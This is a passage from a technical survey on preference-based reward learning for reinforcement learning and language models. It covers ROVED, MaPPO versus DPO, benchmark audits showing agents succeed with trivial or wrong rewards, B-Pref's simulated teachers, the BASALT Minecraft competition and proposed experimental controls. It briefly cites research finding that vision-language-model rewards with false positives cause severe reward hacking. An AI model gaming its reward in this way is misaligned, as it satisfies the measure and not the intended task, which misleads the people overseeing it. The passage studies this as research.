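Ghosh and colleagues call the teacher an "oracle" that may be a human or a large vision-language model. An earlier version, *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), describes the labels as human feedback. But neither paper describes any participants, instructions or labelling interface. Five runs of PEBBLE with 25,000 labels each would have taken people 104 to 174 hours, and would have produced only one curve on one task. ROVED builds on PEBBLE, which Lee and colleagues tested on Meta-World using only a scripted teacher. The savings are therefore best read as savings in scripted labels. People might find the pairs that ROVED selects harder to judge than average, and the experiments could not reveal that.

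In one set of experiments, the teacher was the large vision-language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ghosh and colleagues followed the procedure in *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which replaces people entirely. The first prompt gives the model two single images and the task description, and asks it to describe and compare how well each image achieves the goal. A second prompt includes that description and asks for a label. Pairs labelled "no difference" are discarded. Comparing images led to better policies than asking for a numerical score for each image. The way images were presented still mattered with later models. *VARP* (2025) draws the robot's path onto the final image, which improved label accuracy on Meta-World by about 15 to 20%.

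With Gemini as the teacher, ROVED performed as well with 10,000 queries as Wang and colleagues' procedure did with 20,000. Each query took about five seconds, so the 10,000 fewer queries saved about 14 hours as well as the fees. Because the test used the expensive teacher itself, the result does not depend on whether a script is a fair substitute for a person. High fees limited the test to a few tasks.

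### Errors that nobody checks

ROVED's main weakness is that a wrong label can look trustworthy. Suppose the embedding model gives high scores to any image in which the gripper touches the door handle, whether the door is open or shut. It will then rank an image of the gripper touching the handle of a closed door above one of an open door with the gripper withdrawn. The reward model learns from thousands of such labels and comes to give them a probability of 90%. The divergence is then 0.1, so the program keeps the label and the teacher never sees the pair. The two models' agreement is poor evidence that the label is correct here, because the reward model learned from the embedding model's labels.

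The filter's theory does not cover an embedding model's mistakes. It relies on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so random mistakes stand out by their high loss. But an embedding model's mistakes are systematic. If it misjudges every picture of a hand on a handle, the reward model will learn that mistake early, as it would any general pattern. Cheng and colleagues tested their filter on the easier problem of labels that a script had reversed at random. Even so, they warn that wrong selections accumulate, and they pretrain the reward model on PEBBLE's novelty reward to give it a better start.

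Reversing labels also risks changing a correct label when the reward model is confident but wrong. With 50-step segments, an average difference of 0.14 in predicted reward per step is enough to reach the threshold.

The most direct evidence comes from the 2025 version, where Ghosh and colleagues applied the filter to the embedding model's labels without any teacher. The agents did not improve significantly, and the researchers concluded that filtering had amplified the errors. In the 2026 experiments, ROVED also got worse over time when the teacher's answers were used to train only the reward model, leaving the embedding model unchanged. Sending the teacher random pairs worked less well than sending uncertain ones, but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of labels.

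The full method succeeded on all eight tasks, so unchecked errors did not prevent success there. But Ghosh and colleagues do not report how many of the trusted or reversed labels were wrong, although a script with access to the true reward could have counted them. They plotted the embedding model's scores along five expert recordings per task, and the scores rose more steadily after adaptation. Those recordings all end in success, so they cannot show whether failed attempts also get high scores. That kind of error matters most when an agent is trained to seek high scores. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* found that several rewards based on vision-language models performed poorly in training, and a case analysis showed that frequent false positives can lead to severe reward hacking.

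A simple safeguard would be to send the teacher a few random pairs from the trusted group as well. If 10% of that group's labels were wrong, checking 50 would reveal about five errors. Changing the loss can help with scattered errors, though it would not expose a mistake that both models share. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes the mean absolute error as better suited to noisy labels than cross-entropy. A label to which the reward model assigns a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9 to a cross-entropy loss but only about 1 to an absolute error, so it has less influence on the network.

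Other work uses the pretrained model only to extend human answers to more data. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* takes a handful of human labels and matches recordings through a video model's embeddings to label many more pairs. Each new label's preference therefore comes from a human answer, although a bad match can still copy that answer to the wrong pair.

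### Direct preference optimisation

For language models, a pretrained reward model can identify the better of two answers and give a number for how much better it is. MaPPO adds that number to direct preference optimisation (DPO), the baseline without a separate reward model in the AIHF experiments.

DPO starts from the usual goal of earning a high reward without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before this training. The best policy for that goal multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Turned around, this means that any policy $\pi_\theta$ implies a reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

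$$R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A constant that depends only on the prompt cancels when two answers are compared. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO objective, in which $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(R(y_w) - R(y_l)\big).$$

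The loss depends only on the difference, so training can reduce it by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, argue that this does most harm when both answers are good. Their objective changes one factor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(R(y_w) - \Delta_r R(y_l)\big).$$

An existing reward model scores each of the two answers from 0 to 1, and $\Delta_r$ is the difference between the scores. When $\Delta_r$ is 1, the objective is the same as DPO's.

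### Two nearly equal answers

Lan and colleagues give the example of two answers to the question of how long a printer takes to print 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both answers divide 200 by 17 and round to 12 minutes, with slightly different wording. The reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91, so $\Delta_r$ is 0.04. The table compares the losses for three possible changes to the language model, with $\beta = 0.1$ as in the experiments.

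| Change in log-probability | Preferred | Rejected | DPO loss | MaPPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Raise the preferred answer | +10 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Lower both | −10 | −50 | 0.02 | 1.17 |

Of the three options, making both correct answers less likely gives the lowest loss under DPO. Under MaPPO, it gives a higher loss than leaving the model unchanged, and only making the preferred answer more likely reduces the loss. At the start of training, DPO pushes the rejected answer down as hard as it pushes the preferred one up, while MaPPO pushes the rejected answer down only 4% as hard.

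Measured log-probabilities show part of this effect. DPO lowered the preferred answer's log-probability from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. The rejected answer, which was also correct, still became far less likely with MaPPO, falling from −43.4 to −321.1, compared with −443.2 with DPO.

On other pairs with a score gap of at most 0.1, DPO lowered the likelihood of the preferred answer 78% of the time and MaPPO 23% of the time. For gaps above 0.5, the figures were 6.5% and 4.5%, which is consistent with the change mattering mainly for near-ties.

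The name stands for "maximum a posteriori", the term for choosing the most probable hypothesis under Bayes' rule, but the link to Bayes' rule is loose. Lan and colleagues multiply the likelihood by

$$\frac{e^{R(y_w)}+e^{R(y_l)}}{e^{R(y_w)}+e^{\Delta_r R(y_l)}}$$

and call this factor a prior probability. It exceeds 1 whenever $R(y_l)$ is positive and $\Delta_r$ is below 1. With $R(y_w)=0$, $R(y_l)=1$ and $\Delta_r=0.04$, for example, it is 1.8. A real prior belief that two answers are equally good would also pull their rewards together. MaPPO does something else as the gap approaches zero, which is to ignore the rejected answer and keep raising the preferred one. It is easier to understand as DPO with a weight on the rejected answer, and Lan and colleagues also describe it as a weighting mechanism.

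### Better results from the same labels

Lan and colleagues trained seven open-weight language models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows win rates for five of them on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. Arena-Hard uses technical problems and compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers in both.

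| Model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, MaPPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 30.6% | 14.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.5% | 28.4% | 22.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.7% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.2% | 45.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 46.3% | 51.7% | 81.4% | 87.1% |

Most of these gains are well above the margins of error. The improvements were small on MT-Bench, where most of the models already scored above 8 out of 10. MaPPO also did better than a method that trains the implied reward gap to match the reward model's gap. On Qwen2.5 7B, that method scored 32.8% on AlpacaEval, barely above DPO, so how the objective uses the reward model's scores seems to matter.

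Direct comparisons between the two versions of a model show a more modest improvement. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, MaPPO's answers won 53 to 54% of the time at four model sizes. People favoured them more clearly when five raters judged each of 1,000 pairs of answers from Qwen2.5 7B, with a majority preferring MaPPO's answer in 59% of the pairs.

These results don't show that MaPPO needs fewer labels. For each prompt, the language model wrote eight answers, and a reward model picked the best and the worst to form a pair. DPO and MaPPO trained on the same pairs in the main comparison, and no experiment reduced the number of pairs. The policy learns more from each pair with MaPPO because it uses the difference between the two scores, while DPO uses only their order. The reward model was trained on earlier human comparisons, which the experiments don't count.

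Because one reward model supplies both the label and the prior, the two can also never disagree. Lan and colleagues repeated the test with a weak reward model, and MaPPO still improved on DPO, by 2.0 points on AlpacaEval and 4.9 on Arena-Hard for Qwen2.5 7B. But the weak model had also chosen the pairs, so the test doesn't show how MaPPO performs with a bad prior and good labels. If people supplied the labels, they would sometimes prefer the answer with the lower score. $\Delta_r$ would then be negative, and the objective as written would make the rejected answer more likely too. A project with human labels would need a rule for these pairs, where the person's label adds most to what the reward model already contains.

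## How the choice of benchmark changes the result

A claim that prior knowledge saves labels means that an agent with the prior reaches some benchmark score after fewer queries. That score is evidence about reward learning only if an agent with a useless reward would score much lower. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested this in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* by replacing every reward in recorded data from popular benchmarks with zero or with the same constant. Agents still learned many of the tasks about as well as they did with the true rewards. The finding first appeared in an early version of the paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021).

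### Why recordings can teach a task without a reward

The benchmarks were for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings without letting the agent act during training. If the agent overrates an untried action, it can't correct the error by trying the action, as an ordinary agent would, so it may come to rely on the mistake. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions. If the recordings show the task done well, the policy will behave well whatever the reward is.

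The main experiments used advantage-weighted regression, which trains a policy $\pi$ to copy recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(R_{s,a}-V(s)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of recordings, $R_{s,a}$ is the total reward that followed action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s)$ is the expected total from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour better actions. If every reward is zero, $R_{s,a}$ and $V(s)$ are zero too, so every action gets a weight of 1. The algorithm then just imitates the recordings, which is called behavioural cloning.

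A constant reward has the same effect if all the recordings are equally long, but a policy can learn more from it if some end early. Suppose the reward is 1 per step and two recordings pass through the same state. In one, the robot falls after 4 more steps, and in the other it keeps going for 10. The expected total is 7, so with $\beta = 3$ the weights are $e^{-1}$ and $e^{1}$, or 0.37 and 2.7. The policy copies the robot that stayed up about seven times as strongly, although the reward has no term for falling.

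### The audit

Shin and colleagues tested 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings for offline learning. Some datasets contain random movement, some come from a partly trained ("medium") agent and some from an expert. The researchers measured how much an agent loses without the true reward by

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(G-\max(A,Z,U),\,0\big)}{G-\min(A,Z,U)}\times 100\%.$$

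$G$ is the score after training on the true reward, $A$ the score with every reward set to the dataset's average, $Z$ the score with every reward set to zero, and $U$ the score of a policy that acts at random. The table shows seven of the datasets, with scores averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze (Maze2D-umaze) | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
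| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| Half Cheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Half Cheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Hopper, random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0% |

For the small maze, the formula gives a degradation of $(104.4-56.5)/(104.4-49.5)$, or about 87%. The maze recordings show a ball travelling between random points, so copying them does not take the ball to the goal. The medium recordings of Hopper, a one-legged robot, already show it moving forward. The constant reward did better than the true one on Hopper, so the degradation is zero.

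Early endings probably affected the results on the random Hopper data. Copying the random movement with a zero reward scored 29.1, while using a constant reward scored 129.8, slightly more than the true reward. The constant reward favours the recordings in which the robot happened to stay up longest.

Shin and colleagues used a threshold of 20% to choose five of the 17 datasets for their main experiments. One of the five was a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm operates a microwave, a kettle and other objects. The paper lists a degradation of 25% for this dataset, although the true and zero rewards both score 0.3. Rounding could explain the discrepancy, since the paper rounds the kitchen scores too coarsely to check the percentages. In another kitchen dataset, the constant reward scores 0.5 and the true reward 0.3. The formula therefore gives 0%, but the paper lists 16.7%, which rounding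 cannot explain.

Whether a task needs a reward also depends on the algorithm. On recordings of everything a Half Cheetah agent did during partial training, advantage-weighted regression lost only 4.6% without the true reward. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates for unrecorded actions, lost 73% by the same formula. A trivial-reward test therefore has to use the same algorithm as the experiment it checks. A degradation of zero can also mean that the algorithm failed even with the true reward. In the medium maze, the BEAR algorithm scored 18.6 with the true reward, less than the random policy's 44.8.

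### Fifteen queries in a maze

The researchers' own method, offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL), takes all its queries from the recordings, so the agent never has to act. In the version that did best, the program trains seven reward models on the labels and queries pairs on which they disagree. If a fraction $p$ of the models rates the first segment higher, their disagreement is measured as $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the models split evenly. The learned reward then scores every recorded step, and an offline algorithm trains the policy.

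In the small maze, 15 queries to a scripted teacher brought the agent close to the performance it reached when given the true reward for a million recorded steps. The next table compares OPRL with the better trivial reward from the audit. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches training on the true reward. OPRL used 10 queries in the small maze, 15 in the medium one and 200 for Half Cheetah.

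| Dataset | Better trivial reward | OPRL, random queries | OPRL, chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| Medium maze | −11 | 72 | 86 |
| Half Cheetah, random | 80 | 96 | 114 |
| Merging traffic, random | −73 | 110 | 89 |
| Hopper, medium | 104 | 90 | 94 |

OPRL with chosen queries scores 94 in both the small maze and Hopper. In the maze, this is 81 points better than the score with a trivial reward, which is the same number at every step, so the agent clearly learned something from the labels. On Hopper, OPRL scores 10 points worse than the trivial reward, but the 94 on its own could be mistaken for evidence that OPRL had recovered nearly all of the reward.

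It is less certain that choosing queries carefully helps than that using queries helps at all. In the medium maze, chosen queries beat random ones by 15 points, but the advantage shrinks to 1 point with an average that gives less weight to outlying runs. In the small maze, when conservative Q-learning trained the policy, random queries scored 87 and chosen ones 55.

Shin and colleagues also designed tasks that the recordings never show from start to finish. In an open maze, an agent learned from preferences to circle continuously, although the data contained only trips between random points. Another test used 1,000 recordings of a cart with a pole attached, moving at random. On average, the pole was balanced and in view for 23 of 200 steps in the recordings, and for 111 steps after preference learning. When the goal was to spin the pole anticlockwise, the number of steps spent doing so rose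 from 72 to 190. Imitation alone would be unlikely to produce such gains, so these tasks are much better tests of a learned reward.

Six people then taught an agent to reach a goal in the medium maze. Using 15 of each person's labels, the agents scored 117 on average with chosen queries and 120 with random ones, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. All six also successfully taught the circling behaviour. But each person had answered 100 queries for the maze task, because the reward models could not retrain fast enough to choose the next query while someone waited. The program picked its 15 from those answers. The study therefore shows that 15 human labels can be enough, but it did not reduce the participants' work.

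### Why wrong rewards can still work

Imitation explains why trivial rewards work on expert data, but some agents trained with a wrong reward do better than the recordings they learned from. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents to study this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The wrong rewards were zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. In the medium Hopper data, the robot stayed up for an average of 457 of a possible 1,000 steps. Behavioural cloning reached 541. ATAC, a strongly pessimistic offline algorithm, reached 808 with the true reward and at least 997 with each of the three wrong ones.

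The cause is pessimism, applied here to anything that might lead outside the recorded situations. Recordings of a robot that falls stop at the fall, so the agent has no evidence about what comes next and avoids getting there. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0,$$

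where $V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}$ is the policy's expected total under the possibly wrong reward $\tilde r$. The cost $c$ is 1 for every combination of state and action missing from the data and 0 for the rest, so the constraint keeps the policy inside the data. If every way of staying inside the data is also a good way to do the task, the reward hardly matters.

The Half Cheetah results support this explanation. Episodes there always last 1,000 steps, so no recording ends early, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The reward also mattered more for Hopper recordings from many different policies, because an agent can stay close to these recordings in many ways, not all of them good. More varied data therefore makes a dataset a better test of reward learning, but also makes the agent more vulnerable to a bad reward.

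The agents trained on wrong rewards got a little help from the true reward. For most of the algorithms, Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, and chose the setting with the best benchmark score. The final results came from new runs, but choosing the settings this way required the true reward.

On Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, the result depended on how successful recordings ended. Li and colleagues ended each recording when the arm reached its goal and marked the last state as final, which offline algorithms treat as a place where the agent can stay forever. Failed attempts stopped after 500 steps without that mark. With this setup, the two most pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat imitation when trained with wrong rewards. In the original environment, every recording lasts 500 steps whether it succeeds or fails, and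 Li and colleagues say that this advantage generally disappears.

They recommend that researchers train every offline method on wrong rewards as well as the true one, and summarise the results for a dataset as

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\big(J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negative}}),\,0\big)}.$$

$J^*$ is the best achievable score, and the other terms are the scores with each wrong reward. If the best score is 100 and the worst of the wrong rewards gives 20, the bias is 1.25. If the worst gives 90, the bias is 10, and a high score on that dataset is weak evidence that the reward is correct.

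### Datasets built in response

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets because agents could learn D4RL tasks even with wrong rewards. The main datasets contain the experience that robot-arm agents collected while learning Meta-World tasks. The table shows success rates with 500 scripted labels, including those for LiRE, the researchers' own method.

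| Task | True reward | Plain preference learning | OPRL | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 88% | 10% | 12% | 67% |
| Close a box | 93% | 10% | 5% | 52% |
| Turn a dial | 75% | 50% | 54% | 79% |
| Sweep | 98% | 80% | 94% | 78% |
| Open a drawer | 100% | 98% | 94% | 99% |

On the first two tasks, a poor learned reward leads to a poor policy, so the data alone are not enough. The methods differ little on the drawer-opening task. Doubling the number of labels did not improve plain preference learning on the button-pressing task, where it still succeeded only 9% of the time.

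LiRE uses no prior knowledge of the task. It inserts each new segment into a ranked list by binary search, so each comparison implies about 11 ordered pairs on average. It also replaces the exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear function, which accounts for part of its gain. With 200 labels, LiRE did better than plain preference learning with 1,000. Many of the reductions credited to priors are no larger than this, so a prior may appear to save fewer queries when it is compared with a more efficient baseline.

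Some later work adopted these datasets, including *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which gives the survival instinct as a reason. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) tests on data from agents that explored without a task, so imitating that data should not produce useful behaviour. Older datasets are still used. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses D4RL's locomotion recordings alongside Meta-World, with human labels for one Hopper dataset and scripted labels for the rest.

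Human labels do not solve the problem if the agent could learn the task without them. In the audit, a constant reward did slightly better than the true one on that Hopper dataset, though the algorithms that Li and colleagues tested generally did worse on it with wrong rewards. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), the people who labelled the D4RL data were also experts rather than ordinary users, and they followed specific criteria when comparing the recordings.

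### Episodes that end on failure

Agents that learn by acting in their environment can also benefit from a trivial reward. Hopper's episode ends if the robot drops too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast. Its true reward at each step is

$$r = 1 + \text{forward speed} - 0.001\,\lVert\tau\rVert^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the force applied at the joints. If an experimenter replaces this with a constant reward of 1, the agent's total is the number of steps before it falls, so it learns to stay up. Standing still for 1,000 steps would then score about 1,000 on the true reward. A robot that hopped forward at two metres per second for the same time would score about 3,000. The constant reward can therefore earn a third of that score with no information about moving forward.

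When falling ends the episode, an agent given a constant reward of −1 per step does best by falling immediately. When success ends the episode, the agent learns to finish quickly if the constant is −1 and to put off finishing if it is +1. Shin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a reward of +1 or −1 at every step is often enough to match agents trained on a benchmark's real reward.

This is a particular problem for preference learning, because the labels don't determine the overall level of the reward. If episodes end when a robot falls, a reward model with mostly positive values may teach it to stay up, while one with mostly negative values may teach it to fall, even if both fit the labels equally well. The outcome can depend on how a programmer normalised the reward model. A hand-written prior sets this level, so it could seem to save hundreds of labels just by making the reward positive.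 Giving every episode the same length removes this effect, and the 2017 experiments took a similar precaution by hiding such endings from the agent.

### Scripted teachers with human faults

Even on a task that needs a good reward, the result depends on who answers the queries. Most scripted teachers detect the smallest difference in reward and never make mistakes. B-Pref, the benchmark that standardised label budgets, adds five less reliable teachers. Its general formula for the probability of preferring segment $i$ to segment $j$ is

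$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^j_t,a^j_t)\big)}.$$

$H$ is the segment length, $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient, and $\gamma$ below 1 makes the teacher give more weight to the end of the segment. Each of the five teachers has one fault or habit.

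| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Answers at random with the probabilities above, using $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer to 10% of queries |
| Short-sighted | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so the last 10 of 50 steps carry 65% of the weight |
| Skipping | Discards a query if both segments are poor |
| Equal | Calls two segments equally good if their rewards are close |

B-Pref's thresholds for "poor" and "close" rise as the agent improves. If the current policy earns 400 in a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step segment earns 20 on average, and both thresholds are a tenth of that, or 2. The skipping teacher discards a pair if neither segment earns at least 2, and the equal teacher declares a tie if the totals differ by less than 2.

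Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking and two robot-arm tasks. To make the comparison fairer, they gave both methods PEBBLE's exploration phase and chose queries by disagreement. PEBBLE still did better in most of the environments, especially on the robot arms, even with less reliable teachers. But both methods often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. A method that seems to need few labels with a perfect teacher may therefore need many more when people provide the labels.

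The ranking of the teachers was less predictable. On four-legged walking, the skipping and equal teachers were more useful than the one that always picked the better segment. Forcing a choice between two almost identical segments gives the reward model a definite label for a difference that hardly matters. The best way to choose queries also varied. Selecting pairs the reward model was uncertain about helped on four-legged walking but had not helped in the Atari experiments.

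The stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the benchmark's reward, which makes results hard to compare between tasks. In the walking tasks, the reward is at most 1 per step. If two 50-step segments differ by 0.02 per step, their totals differ by 1, and the teacher picks the worse one 27% of the time. In the robot arm tasks, the reward can reach 10 per step, so the same relative difference is 0.2 per step, or 5 over the 25-step segments used there, and the error rate falls below 1%.

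The choice of teacher could also hide a real reduction in queries. A prior that brings the agent to the object early gives people clearer segments to compare, as Hejna and Sadigh found with their expert. A test with a perfect scripted teacher would miss this benefit, because that teacher can answer unclear queries just as accurately. All the B-Pref teachers also base their preferences on the benchmark's reward, so none of them would behave like the Atari contractors, who cared about things that the game score left out.

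### Minecraft tasks without a programmed reward

BASALT, a 2021 competition, used no ground-truth reward. The organisers described four Minecraft tasks in plain English and supplied human demonstrations of each. Agents had to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, build a pen for village animals and build a village house. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that contractors judged the entries by watching two agents attempt the same task and picking the better one. A rating system turned thousands of these comparisons into a score for each agent on each task. The table shows the three prize-winning teams, the fourth-placed team and the organisers' baseline, which only imitated the demonstrations.

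| Task | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Make a waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Build an animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Build a house | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

KAIROS relied heavily on hand-written knowledge. The team trained an image classifier on about 82,000 labelled pictures to recognise things such as caves, mountains and animals. A hand-written program used the classifier's output to decide what the agent should do next. The agent learned navigation from the demonstrations, and the team scripted most of the other steps. Apart from small adjustments, Obsidian used no knowledge written for particular tasks. It trained agents on the demonstrations with inverse Q-learning, which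 infers the value of actions from an expert's choices, and gave them a memory of earlier steps. The memory helped the agent stay near a finished waterfall.

NotYourRL followed the method that Ibarz and colleagues had used for Atari, but ran out of time to collect human comparisons. The team instead generated labels automatically, ranking demonstrations above the agent's behaviour, the agent's behaviour above random behaviour, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with more than 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but a model can predict such labels by learning to recognise a human player, without learning what makes a good waterfall. Training the agent on the reward model did not visibly improve it, and the team submitted the agent trained by imitation alone.

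None of the leading teams collected human feedback during training, although the rules allowed up to ten hours of it. The competition therefore shows that demonstrations and hand-written knowledge can achieve a lot without a reward, but not whether adding comparisons would have improved the results. Even the best agents found caves far less reliably than people did, so they still had much room to improve.

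The choice of tasks decided the winner. KAIROS came first because of its score on the waterfall task, and would have come fourth if the average had left that task out. Shah and colleagues also think a second round of judging might have changed the order of the top three.

Human judging also made it harder to develop agents. Without a reward, teams struggled to tell whether a change had helped. The public leaderboard had too few judgements to guide them, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. The scores are also meaningful only within the group of agents that the contractors compared, so they can't be used to tell whether next year's entries are better.

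### Controls for a claimed saving

To show that a prior saves labels, researchers need five controls. Each should use the same learning algorithm, the same data and the same rules for ending episodes as the main experiment.

| Control | What to run | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial reward | Zero everywhere, then a positive and a negative constant | Whether the task needs a reward at all |
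| Prior alone | The full method with no preference labels | Whether the labels add anything |
| Preferences alone | The same method without the prior, at several label budgets | How many labels the prior replaces |
| Misleading prior | A prior that is wrong everywhere, and one that is wrong only in some situations | How many extra labels a mistake costs |
| Human labels | People who cannot see the benchmark's reward | Whether the saving holds for real answers, measured in hours |

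Suppose an agent needs 1,000 labels to succeed 80% of the time without a prior and 200 with one. If a zero reward already gives 78% success, the task can't show what either the labels or the prior contributed. If a zero reward gives 5% but the prior alone gives 78%, the prior is useful, but the 200 labels add almost nothing. If both stay below 20%, the labels and the prior both contribute substantially, and the saving of 800 labels is meaningful.

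The label budgets for the preference-only baseline have to be close enough together to show how many labels it needs to match the method with a prior. If the only budgets tested are 200 and 1,000 labels, the baseline might match it at 300 and the results wouldn't show this. The baseline should also use an efficient query method, since LiRE's ranked lists reduced the number of labels needed without any prior.

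A benchmark should test more than one misleading prior, because the residual method recovered from a reversed reward on a robot arm but struggled with rewards that were prone to hacking. The wrong priors should also resemble mistakes that engineers make, such as rewarding speed and forgetting to penalize damage.

The first four controls can use a scripted teacher, so they need computing time but no human effort. Testing with people is slower, and a project may only be able to run a small study at one or two label budgets. That study should record the time people spend preparing the prior, waiting for queries and answering them. If building the prior takes five hours and saves two hours of answering on each task, it has to be used on at least three similar tasks to save time overall.
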